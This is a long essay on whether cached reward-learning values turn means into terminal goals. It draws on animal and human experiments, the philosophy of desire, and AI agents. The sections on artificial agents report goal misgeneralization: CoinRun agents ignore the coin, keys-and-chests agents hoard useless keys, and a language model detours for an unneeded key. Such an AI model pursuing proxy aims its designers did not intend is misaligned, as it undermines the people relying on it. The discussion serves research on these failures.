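Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, studied what happens when rewards stop. Their 86 participants saw fields of moving coloured shapes and had to judge the colour, the shape or the direction of motion, depending on a cue. For each person, one of these rules paid out on 85 per cent of correct answers and the other two on 15 per cent. After six blocks of 96 trials, the participants took a break and then did another 192 trials, knowing they could earn no more money.

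Participants remained better at the rule that used to pay well. Their odds of answering correctly were about 15 per cent higher than with the other rules, and they answered 1.7 per cent faster. They had used all three rules equally often, so a habit that grows only through repetition can't explain the difference. But Ballard and colleagues expected a habitual goal to make it harder to switch to the other rules, and they found no reliable sign of this. Because the cue told participants which rule to use on every trial, the experiment measured how well they carried out a goal they had been given. A lasting advantage in doing so could simply mean that they had worked harder at the rule while it paid.

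### When the goal comes first

In all these cases a state becomes a target because of the reward that once followed it, but a goal can also shape cached values. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, compared learning from familiar rewards with learning from new images that had no history of reward and mattered only because they fitted the participant's current goal. The images substituted for rewards in learning and produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. An earlier version of the study, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, reports that people seemed to learn from the instructed goals much as they did from the familiar rewards.

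In the TD error, the image takes the place of r. If seeing it counts as a reward of 1, the choice that produces it gains cached value just as if it had produced food, even if the image itself has no cached value. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* puts such outcomes in a separate class from primary rewards, such as food, and secondary rewards, such as money, because their value comes from the person's current goal.

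A goal of this kind can end as suddenly as it began. If the experimenter cancels the instruction, the image should immediately stop counting as a success. But the choices that used to produce it would keep their cached values until the person had made them several more times without success. This is a prediction from the TD update, not an experimental finding. If it is right, people may keep cached values from goals they have given up.

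*Shaping Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning with Model-Based Pseudorewards* (Krueger and Griffiths, 2018) describes a gentler way for a planner to train a model-free learner. The planner computes approximate values from its model and turns them into potential-based shaping rewards for the learner. In a simulated maze with the goal 24 steps from the start, the planner needed 24 rounds of calculation to carry the goal's value back to the start, after which the learner could find the shortest path on its first attempt. These rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but an instructed goal that counts in full every time comes with no such guarantee. Krueger and Griffiths suggest that guilt might work as a negative shaping reward, for instance in a dieter who takes a piece of pie, but all their evidence comes from simulations.

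People who aren't given a goal have to find one, and *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) treats this as an ordinary choice between options of different value. Someone might decide to become a doctor because they have worked out what the salary would let them do, or because they have watched other people become doctors. Goals can also gain value through direct experience. An agent that has often satisfied its needs by first reaching some intermediate state can cache the value of setting that state as a subgoal. Molinaro and Collins admit that the theory becomes somewhat circular, since goals determine what counts as a reward and rewards determine the value of goals. They think this circularity may partly explain habits and addiction. Ballard and colleagues describe a person addicted to a drug who explores new ways of getting it, which a fixed response to a cue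 could not explain.

People are also slow to give up a goal once they have chosen it. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that they weigh costs and benefits carefully while selecting a goal, but that progress towards it dominates their sense of value afterwards. In an experiment that Molinaro and Collins describe, people moving across a grid chose one of two equally distant targets, and an apparently random disruption then left them closer to the other. Most of them kept going to the target they had chosen. If the rat on the ramp did the same, it would go all the way to the platform and gain nothing there, but it would learn that the platform's value was wrong.

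## Cached value in artificial agents

Unlike someone studying a rat, the designer of an artificial agent knows whether it stores any values, and can copy the agent, read its internal activity and edit it. Researchers can therefore check which part of an agent holds a value, and whether that part still affects behaviour after training.

### Where the value sits

Suppose a delivery robot has learned by Q-learning where to collect parcels. Turning towards the north bay has a cached value of 0.9 and turning towards the south bay has 0.6, so the robot goes north. If an engineer changed the 0.9 to 0.5, it would go south.

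An actor-critic robot might also go north, but only because its policy gives that turn a high probability. If the developer deleted the critic after training, the robot's preference would have come from a cached value that no longer exists.

Some methods train language models without a critic. In group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, the model writes several answers to the same question and the group's average score replaces the critic's estimate, so the calculation uses no stored value for a half-finished answer. If one of four answers scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25. Before rescaling, the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25, and training makes answers like the correct one more likely.

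A model trained this way could still form an internal estimate of how well an answer is going, because that would help it decide whether to start again. To show that this estimate works like a cached value, researchers would have to find it in the model's activity and show that changing it changes what the model writes.

Engineers can also deliberately let cached values influence an agent's choices. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated agents that search for a hidden target. Each agent weights model-free action values and a planner's values by how reliable each system has been, then adds a bias from the stored values of radio cues. An outdated cue value would directly affect the agent's choices, as it might in an animal.

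### When the weights stop changing

Developers often freeze a network's weights when they release a trained system, so that it stops learning. Suppose the parcels move to the south bay. The Q-learning robot switches after a few empty visits if it is still learning, but with frozen weights it keeps going north, however many times it finds the bay empty. An actor-critic robot without its critic doesn't calculate the temporal-difference error at all.

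The robot has stopped learning, so this persistence is not evidence for the fourth mark. A better test would restart training and compare the robot with a copy that also gets a reward for reaching the north bay. The copy should keep its preference if that reward is large enough, while the original should lose it.

The result would depend on the training method. A critic produces a negative error whenever an expected reward fails to arrive, but group relative training only compares attempts with each other. If the agent goes to the empty north bay in all four attempts and scores 0 each time, the average is also 0, so every advantage is 0 and the attempts provide no signal for changing the policy. The preference starts to weaken only when the agent goes south in one of the attempts and scores better. Under this method, an outdated preference could persist through many unrewarded attempts without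 being a terminal goal.

Earlier training can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes agents that relied too heavily on their earliest experiences and later learned the rest of their task worse than identical agents trained normally. An experimenter who sees a preference fade slowly should therefore check that the agent can still learn other things at a normal speed.

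Language models have another way to adjust. As Schulz and Scheuber explain, a model's reply depends on its weights and on its context, the text it is given. If a user writes that the north bay is empty, the model can take this into account without any change to its weights. But a new conversation starts without that text, unless the system saves it in a file that the model reads again. The old preference may then return, much as an extinguished response returns when an animal goes back to the room where it was trained, though in the model's case this happens because the correction is no longer there.

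### Agents that learn with frozen weights

The terms "model-free" and "model-based" can describe either how an agent was trained or how it chooses. For a simple table of values, the same term applies to both, but a large network can learn to do things that its training rule does not.

The online discussion *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* considers whether only model-based agents are goal-directed. One participant objects that strong model-free game players, such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, also seem fairly goal-directed. Another example in the discussion is an agent that solves simple mazes by always following the right-hand wall. This agent looks as though it has a goal, although it may contain no model. Appearances are therefore a poor guide to what a trained network is doing, and finding out requires more controlled experiments.

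Wang et al. (2018) used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one step to the next. At each step, the network received the latest observation and its previous action and reward, then produced an action and an estimate of the current state's value. It trained on a series of problems, each with two options that gave rewards with different, unknown probabilities. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new problems. It tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for such problems.

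Since the weights could not change, this learning must have happened in the network's activity. The frozen network adjusted its choices at a rate orders of magnitude higher than the learning rate of 0.00005 used to train it, and this rate rose further when the payouts became less stable.

In another task, only one of two targets gave a reward, and the two sometimes swapped roles. Once the frozen network had tried one target after a swap, its predictions for both changed. A simple TD learner would have had to try both targets to update both predictions.

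Wang and colleagues also gave the network the two-step task. After a win on an unusual screen, the frozen network tended to switch its first choice, as a planner would. The prediction errors of a model-based algorithm accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the network's prediction errors, while those of a model-free algorithm had practically no relation to them.

This shows that model-free training can produce model-based behaviour, but not how the network does it. Ji-An and Mattar (2022) write in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* that it is unclear which learning algorithm emerges in such networks. The training also doesn't reliably produce good results. When Wang and colleagues trained 50 networks on a task that introduced two new images every six trials, only 14 reached top performance. Those 14 needed only one trial to learn which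 of the two images was rewarded.

A network like this can only adapt to changes that its inputs reveal. In a similar experiment, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports that performance fell to chance when the network did not receive its recent rewards as an input. The delivery robot would have the same problem if its inputs didn't indicate whether it had found a parcel. A later version of Wang's network, described in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), needs less new experience because it adjusts its policy from imagined experience. This resembles the replay in Dyna, except that it changes the network's activity instead of its weights.

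Even with frozen weights, a network can assign a state a high value in one episode and a low one in the next, because the value depends on what the network has recently seen. This matters for whether cached values act as terminal goals.

### A model-free network that plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The network has no built-in model of the game and was trained for 250 million steps with a model-free method. Its three layers go through three rounds of computation before each move.

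The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. One set predicted, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another set predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network's activity must contain information about the agent's future moves.

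The predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate with each extra round of computation. In some puzzles, the network seemed to start with a short route that would not work and then replace it with a longer one.

A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's activity. They designed 25 puzzles in which the agent could take either a short or a long path to the boxes, and rotated and reflected each one to make eight versions. The agent normally took the short path. At each square along it, the researchers added the pattern that the probe had learned to associate with "the agent will never step here", and they added a pattern for stepping onto the start of the long path. In another 200 puzzles, they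 used the same method to make the agent push a box along a longer route. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route with these patterns and with random patterns of similar strength.

| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe pattern | Agent's path: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
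| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely, and the effect on boxes was fairly modest in the first layer. Even so, the experiments are strong evidence that the network forms something like a plan and acts on it. The network also began to benefit from extra waiting time at about the same point in training as these internal predictions appeared. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and another type of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

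The network's plans lead to the targets, and getting the boxes there is the task itself, so this doesn't show that it plans for states with cached value, which is the third mark. But the network can revise its route when walls appear or disappear mid-puzzle, even though its training is over. If a network like this had learned to aim for the wrong thing, freezing its weights could preserve the aim while leaving the agent free to find new ways to get there. That would look much more like a goal than a fixed sequence of movements does.

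### Running past the coin

The best-known experiment on agents that aim for the wrong thing uses a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which also ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained actor-critic agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

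The agents did not ignore the coin completely, since they missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and reports the same behaviour. In that repeat, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was.

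At first sight, the end of the level looks like a state that predicted reward and then became a goal, and the critic's values seem to support this. Langosco and colleagues compared the values the critic assigned to 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference.

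However, the policy did not maximize the critic's value. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's value was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. An agent seeking the highest cached value should have stopped there or come back, but all 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The actor and the critic had learned different things from the same training, although they shared most of a neural network.

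This is good evidence that the agent was not pursuing the state with the highest cached value, at least by the end of training. The critic's values had helped shape the policy, but moving right had worked as well as going to the wall on every training level, so training could not have taught the actor the difference.

The behaviour therefore has several possible explanations. The policy may link what is on the screen to moving right without representing any destination. It may aim for a place, which would make the end of the level something like a goal. The network may also have failed to separate the coin from the end of the level, because the two always appeared together. In that case, the end of the level was never a means to the coin, so it cannot have changed from a means into a terminal goal. Parkinson's rats, by contrast, had learned about a cue and sugar water that came one after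 the other.

In another of Langosco's experiments, this kind of confusion arose without a valued place. Agents learned to reach a yellow line that appeared at random points in a maze. When they later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. During training, colour and shape had identified the reward equally well, and the agents generalized by colour.

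*CoinRun* (2023) proposes that an agent form two hypotheses about what the reward is for and let a person choose between them. This would help if training leaves the reward ambiguous, but it would not correct a value that was once accurate and is now outdated.

The "keys and chests" experiment comes closer to showing an agent pursuing a means as an end. The agents were rewarded for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it had already collected.

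An outdated forecast could explain most of this. If opening a chest gives a reward of 1, then picking up a key was worth about 1 in training, ignoring the delay. With six keys and three chests, the last three keys are worth nothing, but a network that learned "a key is worth 1" would value them the same as the first three. The weights did not change during the test, so the agents could not learn from experience that the extra keys were worthless. To apply the fourth mark, researchers would have to continue training the same agents on the new levels and measure how quickly they stopped collecting the extra keys. They could run the same test on the CoinRun agents' tendency to go to the end of the level.

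Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares how likely the agent's path would be if the agent were trying to reach some reward with how likely it would be if the agent were following a simple rule about what to do in each situation. If the path is more likely in the first case, the test counts the agent as goal-directed. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old position were goal-directed. The researchers generated these paths themselves, so this shows only that the test works as intended. The test identifies what an agent seems to be heading for but not why, so it would give the same result for a terminal goal and for an outdated prediction.

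### Devaluation tests for language models

More recent work has tested whether language models are also attracted to things that are useful only as means. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B moved through small mazes presented as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of the moves that took the model off the best route, 75 per cent were towards the key.

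In another maze, two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time, whereas a model with no preference would do so about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same maze without the key.

The key clearly attracted the model, but this was not a devaluation test, because the researchers had not first trained the model to earn rewards with keys. The model may have gone to the key because keys are usually useful in the games and stories in its training data. The instructions also explained what keys and doors do, which may have suggested that the key was relevant.

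Schulz and Scheuber propose a proper devaluation test. Two identical copies of a language model learn by trial and error to give certain responses to certain cues, each for a particular outcome. One copy gets brief training and the other gets extended training. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the copies. Finally, both copies respond to the cues again without feedback.

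The proposal is meant to help explain compulsive behaviour in people, which might come from weak goal-directed control or from excessively strong habits. The two explanations make different predictions for a model that keeps responding:

| What the experimenter checks | Weak goal-directed control | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of training length | Similar responding after brief and extended training | Continued responding only after extended training |
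| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Poor | Intact |
| Silencing the pathway from cue to response | The model keeps responding | The model stops responding for the worthless outcome |

Schulz and Scheuber report no results from this test. They consider the silencing step the most informative, because a language model's training text includes much writing about habits, which the model might imitate. To check for imitation, they would give a copy that has not gone through the test's training a written account of that training and see whether it behaves the same way. Silencing a pathway changes the network but not the text, so differences in the text could not explain its effect. But researchers can only do this if they can tell the parts of the network responsible for habits from those responsible for goal-directed choice.

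Even a clear result would address only the first mark. Schulz and Scheuber leave out the theory that habits grow through repetition because it makes the same predictions here as excessive habit. If the training used no critic, the agent could also keep responding because of a policy that was never based on cached values.

Copies of the same model could help to separate these explanations. As in the comparison suggested earlier for rats, the copies would repeat an action equally often for rewards of different sizes. A previous experiment by Schulz and Scheuber suggests that this comparison is practical. They used sixteen pairs of identical small language models. Both models in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on what it did. In every pair, that model later learned a new task faster.

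## Whether a cached value counts as a terminal goal

Experiments on copies of a model could show how long an outdated preference lasts and what sustains it. Whether the preference is for an end also depends on what counts as an end. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several criteria, and cached values meet some but not others.

An invented case makes the verdicts easier to compare. Nora grew up poor and spent thirty years saving so that she could always pay the rent. She now owns her house, has a pension that covers her needs, and has nobody to leave money to. She knows all this and says so when asked. She still puts a third of her pension into savings every month, even though this means keeping the heating off, and she has just learned how to move money between banks for better interest. Saving therefore has three of the four marks: it attracts her without its old purpose, she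 learns new actions for it, and she makes plans for it. We assume for now that the attraction comes from a cached value left over from when saving kept her safe.

### An agent that considers nothing further

The argument that a cached value makes a state a terminal goal has two premises:

1. An agent values a state for its own sake if it values the state without considering anything further.
2. An agent that chooses by cached values considers only a stored number, which includes no record of the reward it predicts.

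If both are true, the agent values the state for its own sake at the moment of choice.

Premise 2 is true of a simple Q-learner, but premise 1 counts too many things as terminal goals. Someone who walks into the kitchen and forgets why has no further purpose in mind, but they do not value being in the kitchen for its own sake, and they leave once they notice that they have no purpose there. Nora, by contrast, keeps saving even after noticing that she has no further purpose for it.

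*Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) gives a more careful definition. A desire is instrumental if the person has it only because they believe satisfying it will promote some other desire; otherwise it is ultimate. A Q-learner has no beliefs about what leads to what, so none of its attractions can be instrumental in this sense. Nora no longer believes that saving protects her, so her desire to save is ultimate too.

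This conclusion depends on the attraction being a desire. In 1993 the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, uses the case to show that a disposition to act is not enough for desire, since it seems wrong to say that this man wants the radios on. If Nora signed a transfer form each month in the same way, her saving would be neither a means nor an end. Her interest in better accounts suggests that her saving involves more than a disposition to act.

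### A forecast that can be wrong

The opposing argument is that a cached value is a forecast that experience can show to be wrong, and that nothing can show a terminal goal to be wrong in that way.

The forum post *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes a program that computes the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) and stores each number so that it needn't compute it again. If someone overwrites the stored 8 with a 9, the entry is wrong, because it should be the sum of the two numbers before it. But the opening pair of 1s is part of the definition, so changing it produces a different sequence rather than an error. Cached values resemble the later entries in that an ordinary TD learner can find them to be wrong. The learner has nothing to check the reward itself against, so the reward is more like the opening pair.

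By this standard Nora's stored value for saving is an error, because nothing that follows from saving supports it any longer.

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder defend a theory of desire that leads to a similar conclusion. As Pober explains it, to desire something intrinsically is to be organised so that getting it counts as a reward, which is whatever triggers reinforcement learning. The brain tracks both the reward it receives and the reward it expects, and Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the part that deals with received reward. They reject expected reward because a prediction, unlike a desire, is true or false. On this theory, Nora would intrinsically desire to save only if paying money in still acted as a reward when she did it.

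Addiction is a hard case for them. Addictive drugs artificially stimulate the dopamine signal, and a review of their book *In Praise of Desire* notes that this can apparently make intrinsic desires for the drugs grow out of control. According to Pober, they answer that the addicted person's brain persistently predicts more reward than the drug brings, so addictive behaviour does not come from the person's intrinsic desires, and the person is less responsible for it.

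Pober accepts that desires belong to the reward system but identifies them with expected reward. In one of his examples, a man called Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later Homer buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that Homer had not desired a Milky Way since childhood. Perhaps he wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer very much wanted the bar.

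His main argument is that desires make people try to get things, and trying comes before getting. The response to received reward comes too late to cause the attempt, so the desire must be a state of expected reward. This is a convincing account of what moves Homer to act. But Homer's belief that the shop sells chocolate also comes before the purchase, and it is not a desire, so the argument from timing works only for someone who already agrees that desires are states of the reward system.

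A review of Schroeder's earlier book, *Three Faces of Desire*, questions that assumption. Schroeder argues that learning theory explains what reward is, and that to be rewarded is to be given something one desires, so learning theory also explains what desire is. The reviewer objects that this argument uses "reward" in two senses. In ordinary use, a reward is something a person has deserved or worked towards, but the word does not mean that in learning theory.

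Even if Pober is right, his theory doesn't make the state with the cached value the thing desired. In an experiment he discusses, monkeys learned that a light meant they could get apple juice by pressing a lever, and their dopamine neurons came to respond to the light. Pober concludes that the monkeys desired juice, and treats the light as a sign of it. He requires a real connection in the brain between the sign and what it signifies, which a cached value alone doesn't include. The second-order cues that keep their effect after the food has gone bad probably lack this connection to the food. Pober's theory would not count an animal's attraction to such a cue as a desire for food, and it isn't clear what else the animal would desire under his theory. He does allow that people can come to desire a cue intrinsically, and cites the philosopher Peter Railton on how this happens.

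### What a desire is about and what keeps it going

The fact that reward corrects an attraction does not mean the attraction is really to reward, though the forecast argument is often simplified to this inference. Garson's distinction between two kinds of hedonism shows why the inference fails. Inferential hedonism holds that people want other things only because they believe those things will bring them pleasure. Reinforcement hedonism holds that people can ultimately want many things, including other people's welfare, but that these desires last only because of their association with pleasure. A father may want his daughter to be well for her own sake, even if he would gradually stop wanting this without the pleasure that accompanies it.

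Garson adds that people can get this pleasure from imagining that a desire has been satisfied. This can sustain a monk's desire for sex for a lifetime, or a desire for revenge in someone who knows they would not enjoy taking it. He accepts that his theory would be undermined by the discovery that something such as dopamine causes both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, because the pleasure would then not be what keeps the desires going.

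If Garson is right, Nora's desire to save could fade under repeated disappointment without proving that she valued saving only as a means. But his reply is stronger for the father than for Nora. The father gets pleasure from seeing his daughter well, whereas Nora's cached value for saving persists because of a reward that used to come later. In the TD update, the father's pleasure would be part of r, and the security that saving used to bring Nora would be part of γV(s′). This difference remains even if both desires would eventually fade.

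The forecast argument also does not distinguish the stored number from the state it belongs to. It shows that the number 0.9 is not a goal, but someone who holds that cached values are goals only has to claim that the state is a goal.

Part of the disagreement comes from describing different parts of the same agent. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, another forum post, presents an agent in which one part pursues its current desires and another continually adjusts those desires to match the reward function. Together, the two parts maximise reward. Someone who watched Nora's choices for a month would see only that she pursues savings, but over several years they might also see that desire being readjusted to match what saving does for her. If the adjusting part stops working, as it does when developers freeze a network's weights, the agent keeps pursuing the desires it already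 has.

### Motives that outlive their purpose

Long before anyone described cached values, Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that means turn into ends. He held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves, so the link to the original need is "historical, not functional". A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may still long for it after becoming a rich banker. A good workman can't do a careless job even when careful work loses him money. Another of Allport's cases, close to Nora's, is a miser who learned thrift when he was poor and becomes more miserly with the years, although the need has gone.

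Allport's evidence is uneven. The human cases are mostly everyday observations, and he does not rule out other rewards. The banker, for example, may always have liked the sea. Some of the animal evidence resembles modern devaluation tests. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often still performed it when full. Others kept using a long path after learning a shorter one, but only for a time. In another study, rats scratched their ears after an irritant was applied. A month after the experiment began, they were still scratching unusually often, though a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Allport admits that the experiment does not show whether the scratching was permanent.

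Most cached values would not qualify as autonomous motives. Allport says that a conditioned reflex soon dies out unless the original reward sometimes follows the cue, and a cached value fades for the same reason. He also thinks that perfected skills lose their power to motivate. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, but an adult walks to get somewhere. Lasting motives, in his view, are for things people never finish, such as art, science or love. This would exclude the lever pressing of overtrained rats, the behaviour that has best survived devaluation in the laboratory. Saving money fits his description better because the balance can always be higher.

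A cached value could still lead to an autonomous motive if the state became rewarding in itself. Nora might have started saving for security and later begun to enjoy watching the total rise. Her saving would then no longer depend on an old forecast. Cached values could also produce autonomous motives by entering the reward function, as Rigoli proposes. Allport would probably also include a lifelong phobia that began with a single accident, since he uses such cases as examples, but a phobia may last only because of the avoidance trap.

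### Strategies that harden

Writers on internet forums about AI have debated a more general version of Allport's idea. One of them compares goals to genes. A plant's chlorophyll genes came early, and so many other genes now depend on them that evolution can rarely replace them. This can make them look "terminal", as if the plant's other genes existed to pass them on. Human values might have developed similarly. People start with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them, and these strategies become fixed and lead to further strategies. On this account, it is more useful to ask how much influence a goal has over other goals, and how easily a person could replace it, than whether it is terminal.

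One objection is that many people never come to love their jobs, even after decades of working for the money. People also love some things the first time they try them, with no strategy involved. Another objection is that instrumental values depend on beliefs in a way that terminal values don't. Someone who eats spinach only for their health will stop if they learn that it isn't healthy, but someone who likes chocolate doesn't need to believe it's healthy to want it. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an older forum essay, similarly observes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate once they know it's gone.

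The objection about jobs shows that long practice and regular pay do not always turn a means into an end. It leaves open whether they sometimes do, and nobody in the debate has data on how often. Whether people still go to work after the pay stops, and for how long, is a better test than whether they love the job. A newly retired man who sets off for the office on Monday morning has an outdated habit or forecast. If he still goes in every day a year later, unpaid, he probably values something about being there.

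Cached values alone do not explain why a strategy would harden. In the gene analogy, a gene becomes hard to replace because other genes depend on it. In TD learning, the values of earlier states depend on the values of later ones, but this does not make the later values harder to change. When a later value falls, the earlier values fall too. For a strategy to harden, something else would have to sustain it, such as a reward of its own, steady repetition, or a life arranged around it. For instance, Nora's friends may all be thrifty, and she may think of herself as thrifty.

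### Values in the way an agent divides up the world

Both of the opposing arguments assume that an agent has only one way of valuing things, which several philosophers doubt. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, lists various kinds of desires and preferences as ways of valuing things, and counts reward functions separately. Julia Haas, who argues in *Reinforcement learning* (2022) that the field can inform debates about desire, also allows that people assign value on the spot or in retrospect. Nora might therefore prefer, on reflection, to spend more and still feel drawn to save, and neither fact would show that the other was an illusion.

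Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that a simple theory of an agent's values leaves out the state space, the set of states and actions into which the agent divides its situation before it assigns any numbers. The simple theory identifies the agent's values with its rewards, and perhaps its instrumental values with its Q-values. For example, ordering an ice cream has a high Q-value but brings little reward until the ice cream arrives.

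Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha sincerely rejects the religious rules. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and her days still end at sunset. Aronowitz thinks that Masha is ambivalent and in a sense still values parts of her old life. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The way people divide up possibilities reveals things about their values that their current rewards do not.
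2. These divisions have understandable causes, such as language, culture and past commitments.
3. If the divisions merely reflected a person's current values, those values would explain them, and often they do not.
4. The best explanation is that the divisions are themselves part of valuing.

The evidence for the first two steps comes from studies of how people split what they see into events. In one study, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers tended to press when a moving person changed direction, and German speakers did not, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. This shows that the divisions can come from something other than current reward, but not that they preserve old values. Aronowitz says she knows of no study that has tested whether they do.

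Her argument does not apply to every agent. Suppose a designer wants a robot to get out of hedge mazes quickly. The designer can score each possible state space by the expected utility of the best plan it allows, minus a penalty for the computation it requires, and choose the one with the highest score. This robot needs a floor plan of the maze, whereas one that trims the hedges needs to know their heights. In both cases, the way the state space divides up the world follows from the reward, so it adds no further values.

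The idea explains how Nora could keep saving after the cached value of saving has mostly faded. Suppose she divides all optional spending into "necessary" and "waste". The waste category covers ten kinds of outing that she has tried equally often. Nine are worth nothing to her and one, visiting an old friend, is worth 1. A single stored value for the whole category will settle at about 0.1. If the value of saving has fallen to 0.3, she still saves. If she had stored a separate value for visiting her friend, it would be 1 and she would go.

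It is less clear that Masha values the division between meat and dairy. Aronowitz's example of Hamza raises the same doubt. Hamza cares about birds and knows about visible window coatings, but when he buys windows he considers only single and double panes, so he gets glass that is worse for birds than coated glass. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent if he regularly made such mistakes. It seems at least as natural to say that he cares about birds and plans badly, especially if he is upset when someone points out the mistake. Masha might also ask "meat or dairy?" in order to enjoy breaking the rule. Aronowitz acknowledges that many different reward functions could fit one state space, so the division alone can't show whether a person values following the rule or breaking it.

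In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) rejects the distinction between means and ends more directly, arguing that reward is only evidence about a hidden quantity, called basic value, that the mind tries to estimate. In the same way, a person uses the signal at the retina to judge how far away an object is, but the judgment is about the object and not the signal. On this view, every stored value is an estimate, including the value of food, and nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop". The forum post *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* similarly claims that the brain tries to learn about "our values" as though they were facts, whether or not such values exist.

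This view weakens the forecast argument, because being open to correction no longer separates means from ends. It also explains why people can reject artificially produced rewards as misleading. But some states are still valued because of evidence from being in them and others because of what has followed them, and that distinction is the one that matters for cached values. If Nora enjoys having savings, her enjoyment is evidence about the savings themselves, while her memory of always making the rent is evidence about what savings used to lead to. The theory is also hard to test, because basic value is hidden and almost any lasting attraction could be an estimate of it.

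### What keeps the saver saving

So far we have assumed that a cached value makes Nora save, but other explanations are possible. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people can generate reward for themselves by cultivating an appetite for an activity, without any outside event that triggers the reward biologically. Nora may have learned to enjoy saving in this way. She may also still want security and not quite trust her pension, or she may just be repeating what she has always done.

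Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, points out that people can mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one when the two usually occur together, and recommends thought experiments that separate them. Three changes would help to separate the explanations of Nora's saving:

| What keeps her saving | She saves for years and gains nothing | Her bank stops showing the balance | Her bank rules out all future withdrawals |
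|---|---|---|---|
| An outdated forecast | Saving weakens | No immediate change | No immediate change |
| Enjoyment of the growing total | Saving continues | Saving probably weakens | Saving continues |
| A remaining wish for security | Saving continues | Saving continues | She moves to another bank |
| Repetition | Saving continues | Saving continues | Saving continues |

Only Nora's enjoyment of the total would make saving a terminal goal in the sense used here. Hiding the balance from her is an imperfect test, because she could still enjoy imagining it, as Garson's monk enjoys imagining sex.

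How long she keeps saving may not settle the question alone either. Suppose each monthly payment brought her relief worth 1 for thirty years and has brought none for the past ten. The cached value would now be a few millionths with a constant learning rate of 0.1, but still 360/480, or 0.75, if she averages all her experience. A decade of pointless saving would therefore be strong evidence against the value being a forecast if her learning rate is constant, but very little evidence if she averages.
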